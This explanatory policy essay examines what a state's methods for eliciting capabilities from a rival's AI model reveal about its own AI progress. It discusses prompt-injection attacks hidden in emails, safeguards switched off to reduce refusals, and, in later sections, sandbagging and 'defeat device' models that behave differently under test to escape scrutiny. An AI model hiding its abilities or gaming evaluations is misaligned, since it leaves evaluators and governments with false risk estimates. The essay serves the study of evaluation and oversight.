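# What a State's Methods for Testing a Rival's AI Model Reveal About Its Own Progress

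## Capability elicitation and how one state tests another's model

Capability elicitation means getting a finished AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Governments do this when they test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, because a model often performs well below its best when a tester simply asks it a question. A state that tests a rival's model well may reveal how advanced its own AI work is, because some of the skills that bring out a model's abilities are also used to build strong models.

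Suppose a state tests a rival's model on a hundred hacking tasks and the model solves 30. The testing state's own laboratories have an unpublished training method that would raise the score to 60 in a few days. If the testing state uses the method and the model's developer or government sees the result, they learn that such a method exists. They may not learn how it works, but their engineers now know there is something worth looking for. If the testing state holds the method back, it reports 30, and both governments may plan around half the score the model could reach.

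No published work appears to address this dilemma directly. Anyone who wants the arguments has to assemble them from evaluators' practices and from writing on how states could verify an agreement about AI.

### The methods

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a short guide to capability elicitation called *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. According to the guide, elicitation aims to unlock abilities that are latent in a model after training. Most of the techniques it lists require no access to the model's internals.

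Prompting is the elicitation method that takes the fewest resources. A model that can't find the fault in a long program when a tester simply asks for it may succeed when the tester tells it to split the program into parts, state what each part should do and check them in turn.

A tester can also sample many answers and keep the best. If a model gets a problem right one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But a person or program then has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a password that either opens a file or doesn't, and hard for a plan for a laboratory experiment.

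Tools help a model perform better. One that makes mistakes in long arithmetic, for example, can write a few lines of Python, run them and read the result. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working in steps. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the AI Security Institute (AISI) makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The scaffold passes the model's commands to that system, returns the error messages and lets the model try again. Some scaffolds run several copies of a model that criticise one another's work. All of this uses up the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt, and a tester who sets the budget too low may stop a model that was about to succeed.

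Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training a finished model further on a chosen kind of task, such as answering questions from the field under test. The training method in the opening example would be a form of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse less often, which matters because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. The AI Security Institute counts getting around such safeguards as part of elicitation.

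Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, serves elicitation less directly. A tester might train a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model as it works through questions with known answers, then apply the classifier to questions the model gets wrong. If the classifier still picks out the right answer, the model may hold information that isn't in its answers. That would be a reason to suspect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, either by its own choice or because its developer trained it to. It would not be proof, since a model can hold information that it can't use.

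The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If that holds for a rival's model, good elicitation substitutes for a great deal of hardware, so a state might want to keep its best techniques to itself. The institute also calls elicitation part science and part craft, and warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A technique that works on the tester's own models may therefore do little for a rival's until the tester adapts it. That requires more contact with the rival's model and possibly gives the rival more to observe.

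### What a failed test shows

A test result can support claims called capability bounds. A lower bound is a claim that a model can do at least this much, and an upper bound that it can do at most this much.

A lower bound on a model's capability is easier to establish than an upper bound. If the model broke into the target system, it can break into that system, however clumsy the tester was. But a tester who tunes prompts and scaffolds on the same tasks used in the test will get an inflated score, so the AI Security Institute keeps tuning tasks separate from test tasks.

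Failure is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that this tester did not find the ability with these methods. Repeating the same method has limited value. If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3%, but only for that prompt, scaffold and budget. Another tester with a better scaffold might see it succeed half the time.

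Let *S* be the score the tester measured and *B* the best score any method could have drawn from the model. Apart from luck and faulty scoring, *B* is at least *S*. To put a ceiling on *B*, the tester needs a margin *G* large enough that *B* is at most *S* + *G*. *G* has to cover the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the measured score and the score that stronger elicitation would have produced. In the opening example the gap is at least 30 points, and the tester knows this only because it has the stronger method, since nothing in the test that returned 30 would have revealed the gap.

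So an upper bound on a model's capabilities needs strong elicitation, or at least a good estimate of how much more capability stronger elicitation would reveal. How strong it should be depends on whom the tester is worried about. The AI Security Institute adapts its effort to the risk. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should imitate one, and if it is a well-resourced attacker, the elicitation should be more specialised. A state testing a rival's model faces about the most demanding case, because the rival's own engineers are the people most likely to get the best out of the model. They know how it was trained, and they can keep working on it for months after the test.

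Even friendly evaluators make modest claims about how well they elicit capabilities. Before its change of name in February 2025, AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit capabilities close to the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach. It sorted its testing into tiers. The lightest, an automated run of a few days, gives low confidence that the results show the model's most advanced abilities. A standard test adds manual elicitation tailored to the model and takes a week or two, and the deepest takes several weeks and brings in outside experts. The institute called it an open question how far the lighter tests can replace the deeper ones, and where they would produce false negatives. Both the methods and the models have improved since then, but the basic problem remains.

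### Three ways to reach a rival's model

Which methods a tester can use depends on how it gets at the model.

If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, a tester with enough hardware can run it on its own machines without the developer's permission. The tester can then use any method, including fine-tuning and interpretability, and the developer learns only what the tester publishes about the test. Western evaluators have tested Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4, which the US government's testing centre evaluated, and Kimi K3, which was the subject of a joint test. The tester can examine only the models the rival has released, which may not include its best one.

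A tester without the model's weights can send queries to the rival's servers as an ordinary customer. Prompting, repeated sampling, tools and scaffolds all work this way, since the scaffold can run on the tester's own machines. The tester can fine-tune the model only if the developer sells that as a service, and can't use interpretability methods. Every query passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can record it, refuse it or secretly answer it with a different version of the model.

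Heavy querying between the US and China also looks suspicious. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on September 8 three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy American models by distillation, or harvesting their output. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese institute that sent an American model a million test questions might struggle to convince anyone that it was only testing the model. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis of the two governments' AI institutions, recounts that Washington has also used export rules to keep foreign nationals away from one Anthropic model, Fable 5.

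The remaining arrangement is a supervised test on protected hardware. The tested side loads its model onto machines that prevent anyone from copying it, the tester brings its tasks, and people from both sides watch. The two sides negotiate whether the tester may fine-tune the model or look at its internal activity. A sealed test is a supervised test that also keeps the model secret from the tester and the test material secret from the tested side.

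The closest current example is domestic. According to the Asia Society, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. This shows that a developer and a government can bring a commercial model and classified questions together in one place. It is weak evidence about rivals, since neither Anthropic nor the US government had to worry that the other would use the test to catch up.

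### Who does the testing

The main US body for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. The Asia Society says CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license models or block their release.

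CAISI's public role has also become uncertain. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluation reports while agencies carried out a new executive order. The order set up a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, which national security agencies run in coordination with CAISI, and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Asia Society links the secrecy to a concern that published capability thresholds could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. This concern is similar to the tester's dilemma because an adversary could learn from the content of a test, but here the adversary would learn what the government looks for rather than how well it can elicit capabilities.

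The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart, has been building its testing team since November 2023. It tests models before and after release, and it began joint testing with the American institute before either changed its name. It has been fairly open about its methods, and has published Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests. In a guide, it argues that evaluators should share elicitation practices and exchange results "responsibly". Neither that guide nor its account of early lessons discusses what a rival state might learn from them.

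China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025, is the body foreigners most often take for one, but the Asia Society describes it as a network of existing institutions that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. The network includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, as well as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research academy that works on testing and standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also requires security assessments from developers of large language models before it clears their services. According to the Asia Society, China's technical institutes do not appear to have built the ties that would let them test models under classified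 conditions, as the Americans do.

American testers can download China's leading open-weight models. Chinese testers mostly can't do the same with the strongest American models, because the companies keep the weights to themselves. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, but the Asia Society notes that in Washington this argument can easily sound like pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

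### The US-China talks as of December 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended after the administration changed in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to it in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both in a statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described as light on details.

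Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side, wants the channel to let each government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. As of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

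Bessent said on November 10 that the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list that subject. Discussing how each country assesses its own models would be a much smaller step than letting one country assess the other's.

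Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent afterwards stressed their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

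Reports on the September and November meetings mention no agreement that either state may test the other's models. The governments could have made one without announcing it, but the public evidence suggests they haven't. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese outlet Caixin published an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. That would be an odd next topic if the two governments had already moved on to inspecting each other's models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

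Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials believe US-China safety talks offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably learn from the talks too. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, as EconoTimes reported. This condition is hard to meet for elicitation, because a good result can be sensitive even when the method behind it stays secret.

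## What each method shows the tested side

A state can learn four things from the way a rival tests its model. Its engineers may see a technique they can copy, or they may see how skilled the tester is without learning its method. The choice of tasks shows which dangers the tester worries about. If the tester also reports how its own country's models did on the same tasks, the tested state gets a measurement of those models.

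A tester can reveal that it has a method and how well it works without revealing how to reproduce it. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American tester CAISI described attacks on an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The attacks hide instructions in an email or a document to make a model working as an office assistant carry out the attacker's task. Some of them came from an automated system that CAISI built to search for attacks suited to each model. CAISI charted how the success rate changed as the system tried more attacks, but didn't describe how the system finds them. So Z.ai knows that CAISI has such a system and how well it works on GLM-5.2, but can't copy the search method from the report.

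The information also goes out of date at different speeds. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Although this gap is between models rather than testing methods, it suggests that a copied technique would give only months of advantage. Evidence of skill and model scores probably go out of date with the next generation of models. A government's worries change more slowly. If a state learns in 2026 that its rival tests for a particular kind of attack on power grids, it can probably still use that knowledge in 2028.

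### What a published report gives away

Z.ai couldn't watch the test of GLM-5.2, because CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai's API, the interface that outside programs use to query a company's model.

The methods it published were ordinary, and a Chinese engineer would learn very little from them. For most multi-step tasks, it used the ReAct agent, a simple scaffold included in the British institute's Inspect software, with budgets of 500,000 or a million tokens and input tokens counted at a discount. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai itself, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

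The comparison scores are more informative. On ExploitBench, a public test of how well models write attacks on browser software, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57.2%. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off so that they would refuse less often. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. CAISI has therefore published scores that Chinese testers would struggle to measure themselves.

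In its test of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) also put the two countries' models on a single scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher (10^(460/400)). CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of about two months.

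The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 revealed less about the testers, though perhaps more than it seems. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026 and promised to make its weights available by July 27. The two governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

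One of the two tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each built on a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result possible on a task, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

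The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The network has about 20 machines and no active defenders, and an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best two closed models had done so in six and seven.

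The American models in the comparison, which the agencies didn't name, averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, on July 8, the best score CAISI published for that test was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. GLM-5.2's score rose by only three points between the two reports, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the jump. The agencies seem to have tested models much better than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If those models were already on sale, Beijing learned little that it couldn't have guessed. If they weren't, Beijing could still learn how good they were, though not which company had made them.

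UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selective set of tests on Kimi K3, and attributed this to the specifics of the model's "hosting setup". They didn't explain the phrase or say whose machines ran the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the testing Moonshot could watch. Running fewer tests also made the result less certain, because the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so anyone with enough hardware can now test the model without Moonshot watching.

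### What a developer can read in its logs

A test run through the rival's own servers is much more exposed, because the developer can record every query. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep such records, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, pointed out that it isn't clear whether anyone could verify this. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI worried enough about exposure that they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Since even friendly evaluators take that precaution, a state should assume that its rival keeps the logs.

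The best public evidence of what the tested side can learn from such logs comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of harvesting answers from the company's Claude models. It counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek.

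Anthropic worked out a good deal about the laboratories behind the traffic:

- It could see which skills each one wanted. Moonshot's queries covered coding, the use of tools and computer vision, among other things, while MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of tools.
- It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.
- It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans.
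- It saw how fast MiniMax could react. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic could also see at least one of DeepSeek's techniques. The prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic described the technique in public, so anyone can now learn it. The logs showed much more about aims, staff and schedules than about results, and Anthropic didn't report learning how good any of the unreleased Chinese models were.

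This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors. The company favours export controls on chips and used the episode to argue for them, and it published no logs that an outsider could check. Distillation also isn't testing, though a test can involve a similar volume of messages, so size alone doesn't make it less revealing. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, so one pass through the 41 tasks can take up to 12,300 messages. A dozen passes at that limit would come to about as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

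The traffic has grown since February. In a letter to American lawmakers described by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) devoted a section to illicit distillation. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reported more than 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

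A company may also share what it learns from its logs. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. A Chinese institute whose tests of an American model were logged might therefore be showing its methods to several companies and at least one government.

### Prompts and scaffolds

Prompts are the easiest method to copy. A tester that queries the rival's servers gives the developer the full text of every prompt, and the developer can try them the same day. In a supervised test, the tested side may also see the prompts, unless the test is sealed. But most prompts are of little use to a developer, which usually knows best how to prompt its own model. That is presumably why CAISI used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests. And since prompts often transfer poorly between models, one can stop being useful within weeks.

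The subject of a prompt stays useful to the rival for longer. A rival that received a hundred questions about one step in making a nerve agent would learn what the tester fears and, if the questions were precise enough, some of what the tester knows. Bucknall and colleagues note that test sets on subjects such as cybersecurity may contain harmful information, and that a leak could affect national security.

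A scaffold runs on the tester's machines, so a developer who hosts the model receives the text the scaffold sends but not its code. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studied five components common in modern scaffolds: an instruction to split the task into smaller goals, a list of tools, a memory of earlier steps, a format for reasoning and a request to check the work after each step. All five work by giving the model text, so a developer with complete logs could reconstruct most of such a scaffold in a day or two. The developer would also see how many tokens the tester was willing to use.

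The developer can't see what the tester does with the answers. If a tester samples 20 attempts at a problem, the logs record all 20, but not which one the tester kept or how it recognised a good one. For hard tasks, this selection step may be the most valuable part of the method.

Since the components are public, most of the skill lies in choosing and combining them. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five of the best open-source coding scaffolds on 300 software problems, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 problems. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 of those were solved by every scaffold. A tester who chose the right scaffold for each problem would therefore have raised the score from 49% to 61% without changing the model. GPT-4o is an old model, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones that need less help. Still, a rival who saw a tester reliably pick the right scaffold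 for each task would learn of the tester's skill and could copy the choices.

That knowledge should outlast any single prompt. It might be useful for a generation or two of models, until developers train the same habits into the models themselves.

### Fine-tuning data and training code

A tester that uses a developer's fine-tuning service has to upload its training data, and the developer can copy all of it. The service runs the developer's training code, so the tester doesn't reveal its own, but it also can't use an unpublished training method there. To use one on a closed model, the tester would need a supervised test, with both its data and its code on machines that the tested side had helped to set up.

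Training methods are probably the most valuable thing a tester could lose, because a method that improves a finished model may also help to build the next one. Developers guard their own methods for this reason. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. If the rival's researchers improve at that pace on their own, they would catch up with a method that halves the computing power needed in about eight months, and with one that cuts it to an eighth in about two years.

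The training data can be revealing even when the method is standard. If 200 examples double a model's score, the tester must be very good at choosing examples, and the rival can study them to learn why they worked. The examples also show what the tester wanted the model to be able to do. A training set has to contain good answers as well as questions, so on a dangerous subject it may be more sensitive than the test.

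The training also produces an improved model. If that model stays on the rival's machines, the rival can use it directly or train another model on its answers, without understanding the training. The tester would want the rival to delete it, and would want some way to check the deletion.

### Interpretability tools

Developers rarely give outsiders the access that interpretability requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that most outside access to advanced systems is at the developer's discretion and often limited to sending queries and reading the answers. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators have not yet piloted full access to the internals of a closed model. So nobody has observed what a state would reveal by using interpretability tools on a rival's closed model, and one can only reason from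 proposals.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any process on the model without copying the parameters. The tester's code then runs next to those parameters, which are the rival's most valuable secret. The rival will want to know what the code does, because an interpretability tool that records the model's internal activity could also be used to steal the model.

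Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict using two sets. *P*ₑ is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and *R*ₘ is the information that the model's owner needs. The evaluator has a privacy problem whenever the two sets overlap (*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅). The owner may need assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and has good security, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work. Several published designs for private testing settle the conflict in the owner's favour. One requires the owner to read and approve all the evaluator's code, and others assume that the owner can see the whole audit.

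A rival who reads the code can run the technique itself and learns what the tester treats as a sign of deception. If the code contains a classifier that detects when a model is hiding what it knows, the rival's engineers could train their next model until the classifier no longer flagged it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and behaved differently during it. Disclosure would hurt the tester even if the rival had nothing to learn about AI, because the tool might stop working once the rival had seen it, although the general idea behind it could stay useful for years.

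### Elicitation by the tester's own AI agents

A tester can also let its own AI agents do the elicitation. An agent writes a prompt, reads the rival model's answer, works out what went wrong and tries again, thousands of times if necessary. CAISI, a government body, has a similar automated system for finding attacks on GLM-5.2, but it looks for weaknesses rather than hidden abilities.

Researchers are now automating training as well. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a "teacher" model finds out why a "student" model fails and writes hints, partial solutions and descriptions of useful skills to help it learn. The teacher checks its own proposals, and no human designs or reviews them. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents on choosing training data. The agents ran the experiments competently and raised scores, but without guidance they tended to make small changes to what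 they already had. They explored more widely when the researchers gave them more structure.

A rival that logs an agent's queries is collecting output from one of the tester's own models, so in one respect agents reveal more than human testers do. A clever prompt from an agent is evidence of what the tester's AI can do, while one from a human expert is evidence of that expert's skill. The rival can also measure how many times the agent fails before it finds a new approach, and whether it ever finds one. The rival could even train its own model on the agent's queries, which would distill the tester's model.

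Copying the individual prompts would be almost useless to the tested side, because an agent writes them for one model on one day and can write new ones the next. The tested side can also use the logs to judge the agent's ability. That information is valuable for as long as the agent is close to the best the tester's country has, which at present might be a few months.

A tester could avoid most of this by using a model already sold to the public as its agent, since the rival can test that model anyway. The rival might still learn from the instructions people gave the agent. But if the tester has the weights of the rival's model and runs both models on its own machines, the rival sees none of the testing.

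### From a tester's method to its country's frontier

A country that is ahead may still test a rival's model with basic methods, so the tested side can't safely conclude from a simple prompt, a free scaffold and a small budget that the tester's country is behind. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for the United States, it ran the multi-step tasks with the free ReAct agent, even though American models were about eight months ahead by its own estimate.

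A country with strong laboratories can still run a simple test, for several reasons. The tester may want results it can compare across models. CAISI kept its scaffolds and budgets constant for this reason, and noted that its scores on one coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. The tester may not have had the time or the need to do more. UK AISI stated that it "didn't pursue specific elicitation" in its study of open-weight models, and that it probably underestimated the models slightly as a result. Or the tester may be holding back its best methods, though neither agency has given that as a reason.

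A government tester may also lack what its country's laboratories have. Companies don't have to share their training methods with a testing agency, and an outside evaluator knows a model less well than the people who built it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2023 comment on an outside group's audit of one of its models. Anthropic called the group's approach "clever and well-designed", but thought it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their work. Anthropic had seen the final report by then, so it had also learned something about the auditors.

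A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a rival should infer from a plain test. The rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the tester's country is ahead in AI. If the country is ahead, there is a 50% chance that its government testers have an advanced elicitation method. If it isn't, the chance is 10%. Testers who have such a method use it 80% of the time.

The rival will then see an advanced method in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of tests by a country that is ahead, and in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of tests by one that isn't. It will see a plain method in the other 60% and 92%. After one plain test, Bayes' rule gives

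P(ahead | plain) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.92) ≈ 39%.

After one advanced test it gives

P(ahead | advanced) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.08) ≈ 83%.

The rival's estimate starts at 50%, then falls to 39% after the plain test or rises to 83% after the advanced one. As with capability bounds, using an advanced method proves that the testers had it, but a plain test proves very little about what they lacked.

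The result depends on how often testers hold back. If all testers with an advanced method use it only 20% of the time, a plain test barely changes the estimate, leaving it at 48%. An advanced test still raises it to 83%, because holding back makes such tests rarer without changing which kind of country they tend to come from. But perhaps only countries that are ahead hold back, since they have more to protect. If they use their method 20% of the time and the others still use theirs 80% of the time, an advanced test raises the estimate to just 56%, and the rival learns almost nothing about who is ahead from either kind of test.

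Repeated plain tests are also usually not independent evidence. If they were, ten of them would lower the estimate in the first version of the example to about 1%. But an agency that picks a standard scaffold to make results comparable will use it every time, so the tenth plain report adds very little to the first.

An advanced test may not reflect the tester's own progress. The tester may have learned the method from someone it hired from a company, from a published paper that the rival missed, or from an ally. The published assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't specify what each of its two agencies contributed, so even if it had contained a new method, Moonshot couldn't have told whether the British or the Americans had developed it.

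## The case for testing with the strongest methods

A government tests a model for dangerous abilities so that it can prepare for them. If the test underestimates those abilities, the government may prepare for a much weaker attack than the one it faces. Many evaluators therefore think a test should come as close as possible to what a capable user could achieve. The AI Security Institute calls avoiding underestimates a key priority. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a testing guide from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes "maximal capability evaluations", in which testers act as attackers.

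A state testing a rival's model needs to match the skill of the rival's own engineers, whose government may want the model to look weak.

### A rival's reasons to hide abilities

Suppose two states agree to restrict any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. A developer can keep selling a model that scores just below the threshold, so it gains from a low score. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes the same incentive for a model acting on its own, which could escape extra scrutiny by suppressing its abilities. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI companies to financial firms, which tend to game regulators' stress tests. A state might also want a low score so that its rival feels comfortably ahead and slows down.

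But developers often want high scores. DeepSeek's own results put its model much closer to the American frontier than CAISI's did. Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* that Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 to a public leaderboard in April 2025, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. The same developer can want a high score in coding to attract customers and a low score in bioweapons to avoid attention from regulators.

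Ferrara also makes the comparison with Volkswagen and borrows the legal term "defeat device" for an AI system that secretly behaves differently when it is tested. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's device by measuring emissions on the road. A tester who fine-tunes a model, or gives it tools and a realistic task, is trying something similar, because a trick that works under the expected conditions may fail under others. Ferrara's definition covers tricks that a developer installs and tricks that arise unintentionally in training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may deliberately train models to subvert tests of dangerous abilities.

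Even the strongest methods may not be enough against a determined rival. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), evaluation cannot rule out an ability that the other party has an incentive to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) asks for proof that a test would be reliable even if the developer or the model were sandbagging, but says this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Supporters of strong testing can accept these limits because their case requires only that strong methods miss less than weak ones do.

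### When elicitation bounds risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as an attempt to set an upper limit on some measure of risk, such as the number of hidden flaws a model inserts into a company's code each month. The tester builds a similar task, elicits the best performance it can from the model and uses the result to estimate an upper limit for the real risk.

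Redwood distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get out of a model through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do once in use, including anything it held back during the test. The techniques overlap, but the arguments for trusting them differ.

Human-bounding elicitation requires testers to match or exceed the labour and skill of the attackers they stand in for. Redwood imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all lone-wolf terrorists and be more skilled person for person. If that team can't get dangerous help from a model, the terrorists probably can't either.

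The argument fails if the attackers are better than the testers, or if methods improve after the test. Redwood doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". It suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the test as methods advance, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. A state testing a rival's model is in a worse position, because it has to match the rival's laboratories rather than a few terrorists, and it can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. These disadvantages are probably the best argument for using every method the state has.

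Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the possibility that a model is performing below its ability. The easier method is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, trained to assist with every request. If a model underperforms because it is reluctant to cause harm, that reluctance will appear on many tasks, and the helpfulness training will probably remove it. This reasoning fails if the model sandbags on only a few important tasks, since the training may not cover them.

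The tester can then fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and measure its performance on others. For this to work, a model that sandbags on the test tasks must also sandbag on the training tasks, and the training must reward better performance and actually remove the sandbagging. Redwood gives several ways this can go wrong:

- There may be too few tasks. If a tester has ten and trains on five, a model that sandbags only on one of the other five will keep doing so.
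- Human experts may be unable to demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to imitate the experts could have made them worse.
- The model may avoid its best strategies during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. If it never tries a strategy, the training can't reinforce it. Redwood thinks people could often counter this by suggesting strategies and checking that the model follows them.

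Redwood is fairly optimistic about removing ordinary sandbagging. "Do not sandbag" is a simple lesson, so a model might learn it from very few examples, just as it can learn to stop refusing requests. If so, a state that suspects a rival's model of sandbagging may need the weights and a standard fine-tuning method more than a secret method. A secret method matters more for human-bounding, where the tester must match what the rival's engineers could add to the model.

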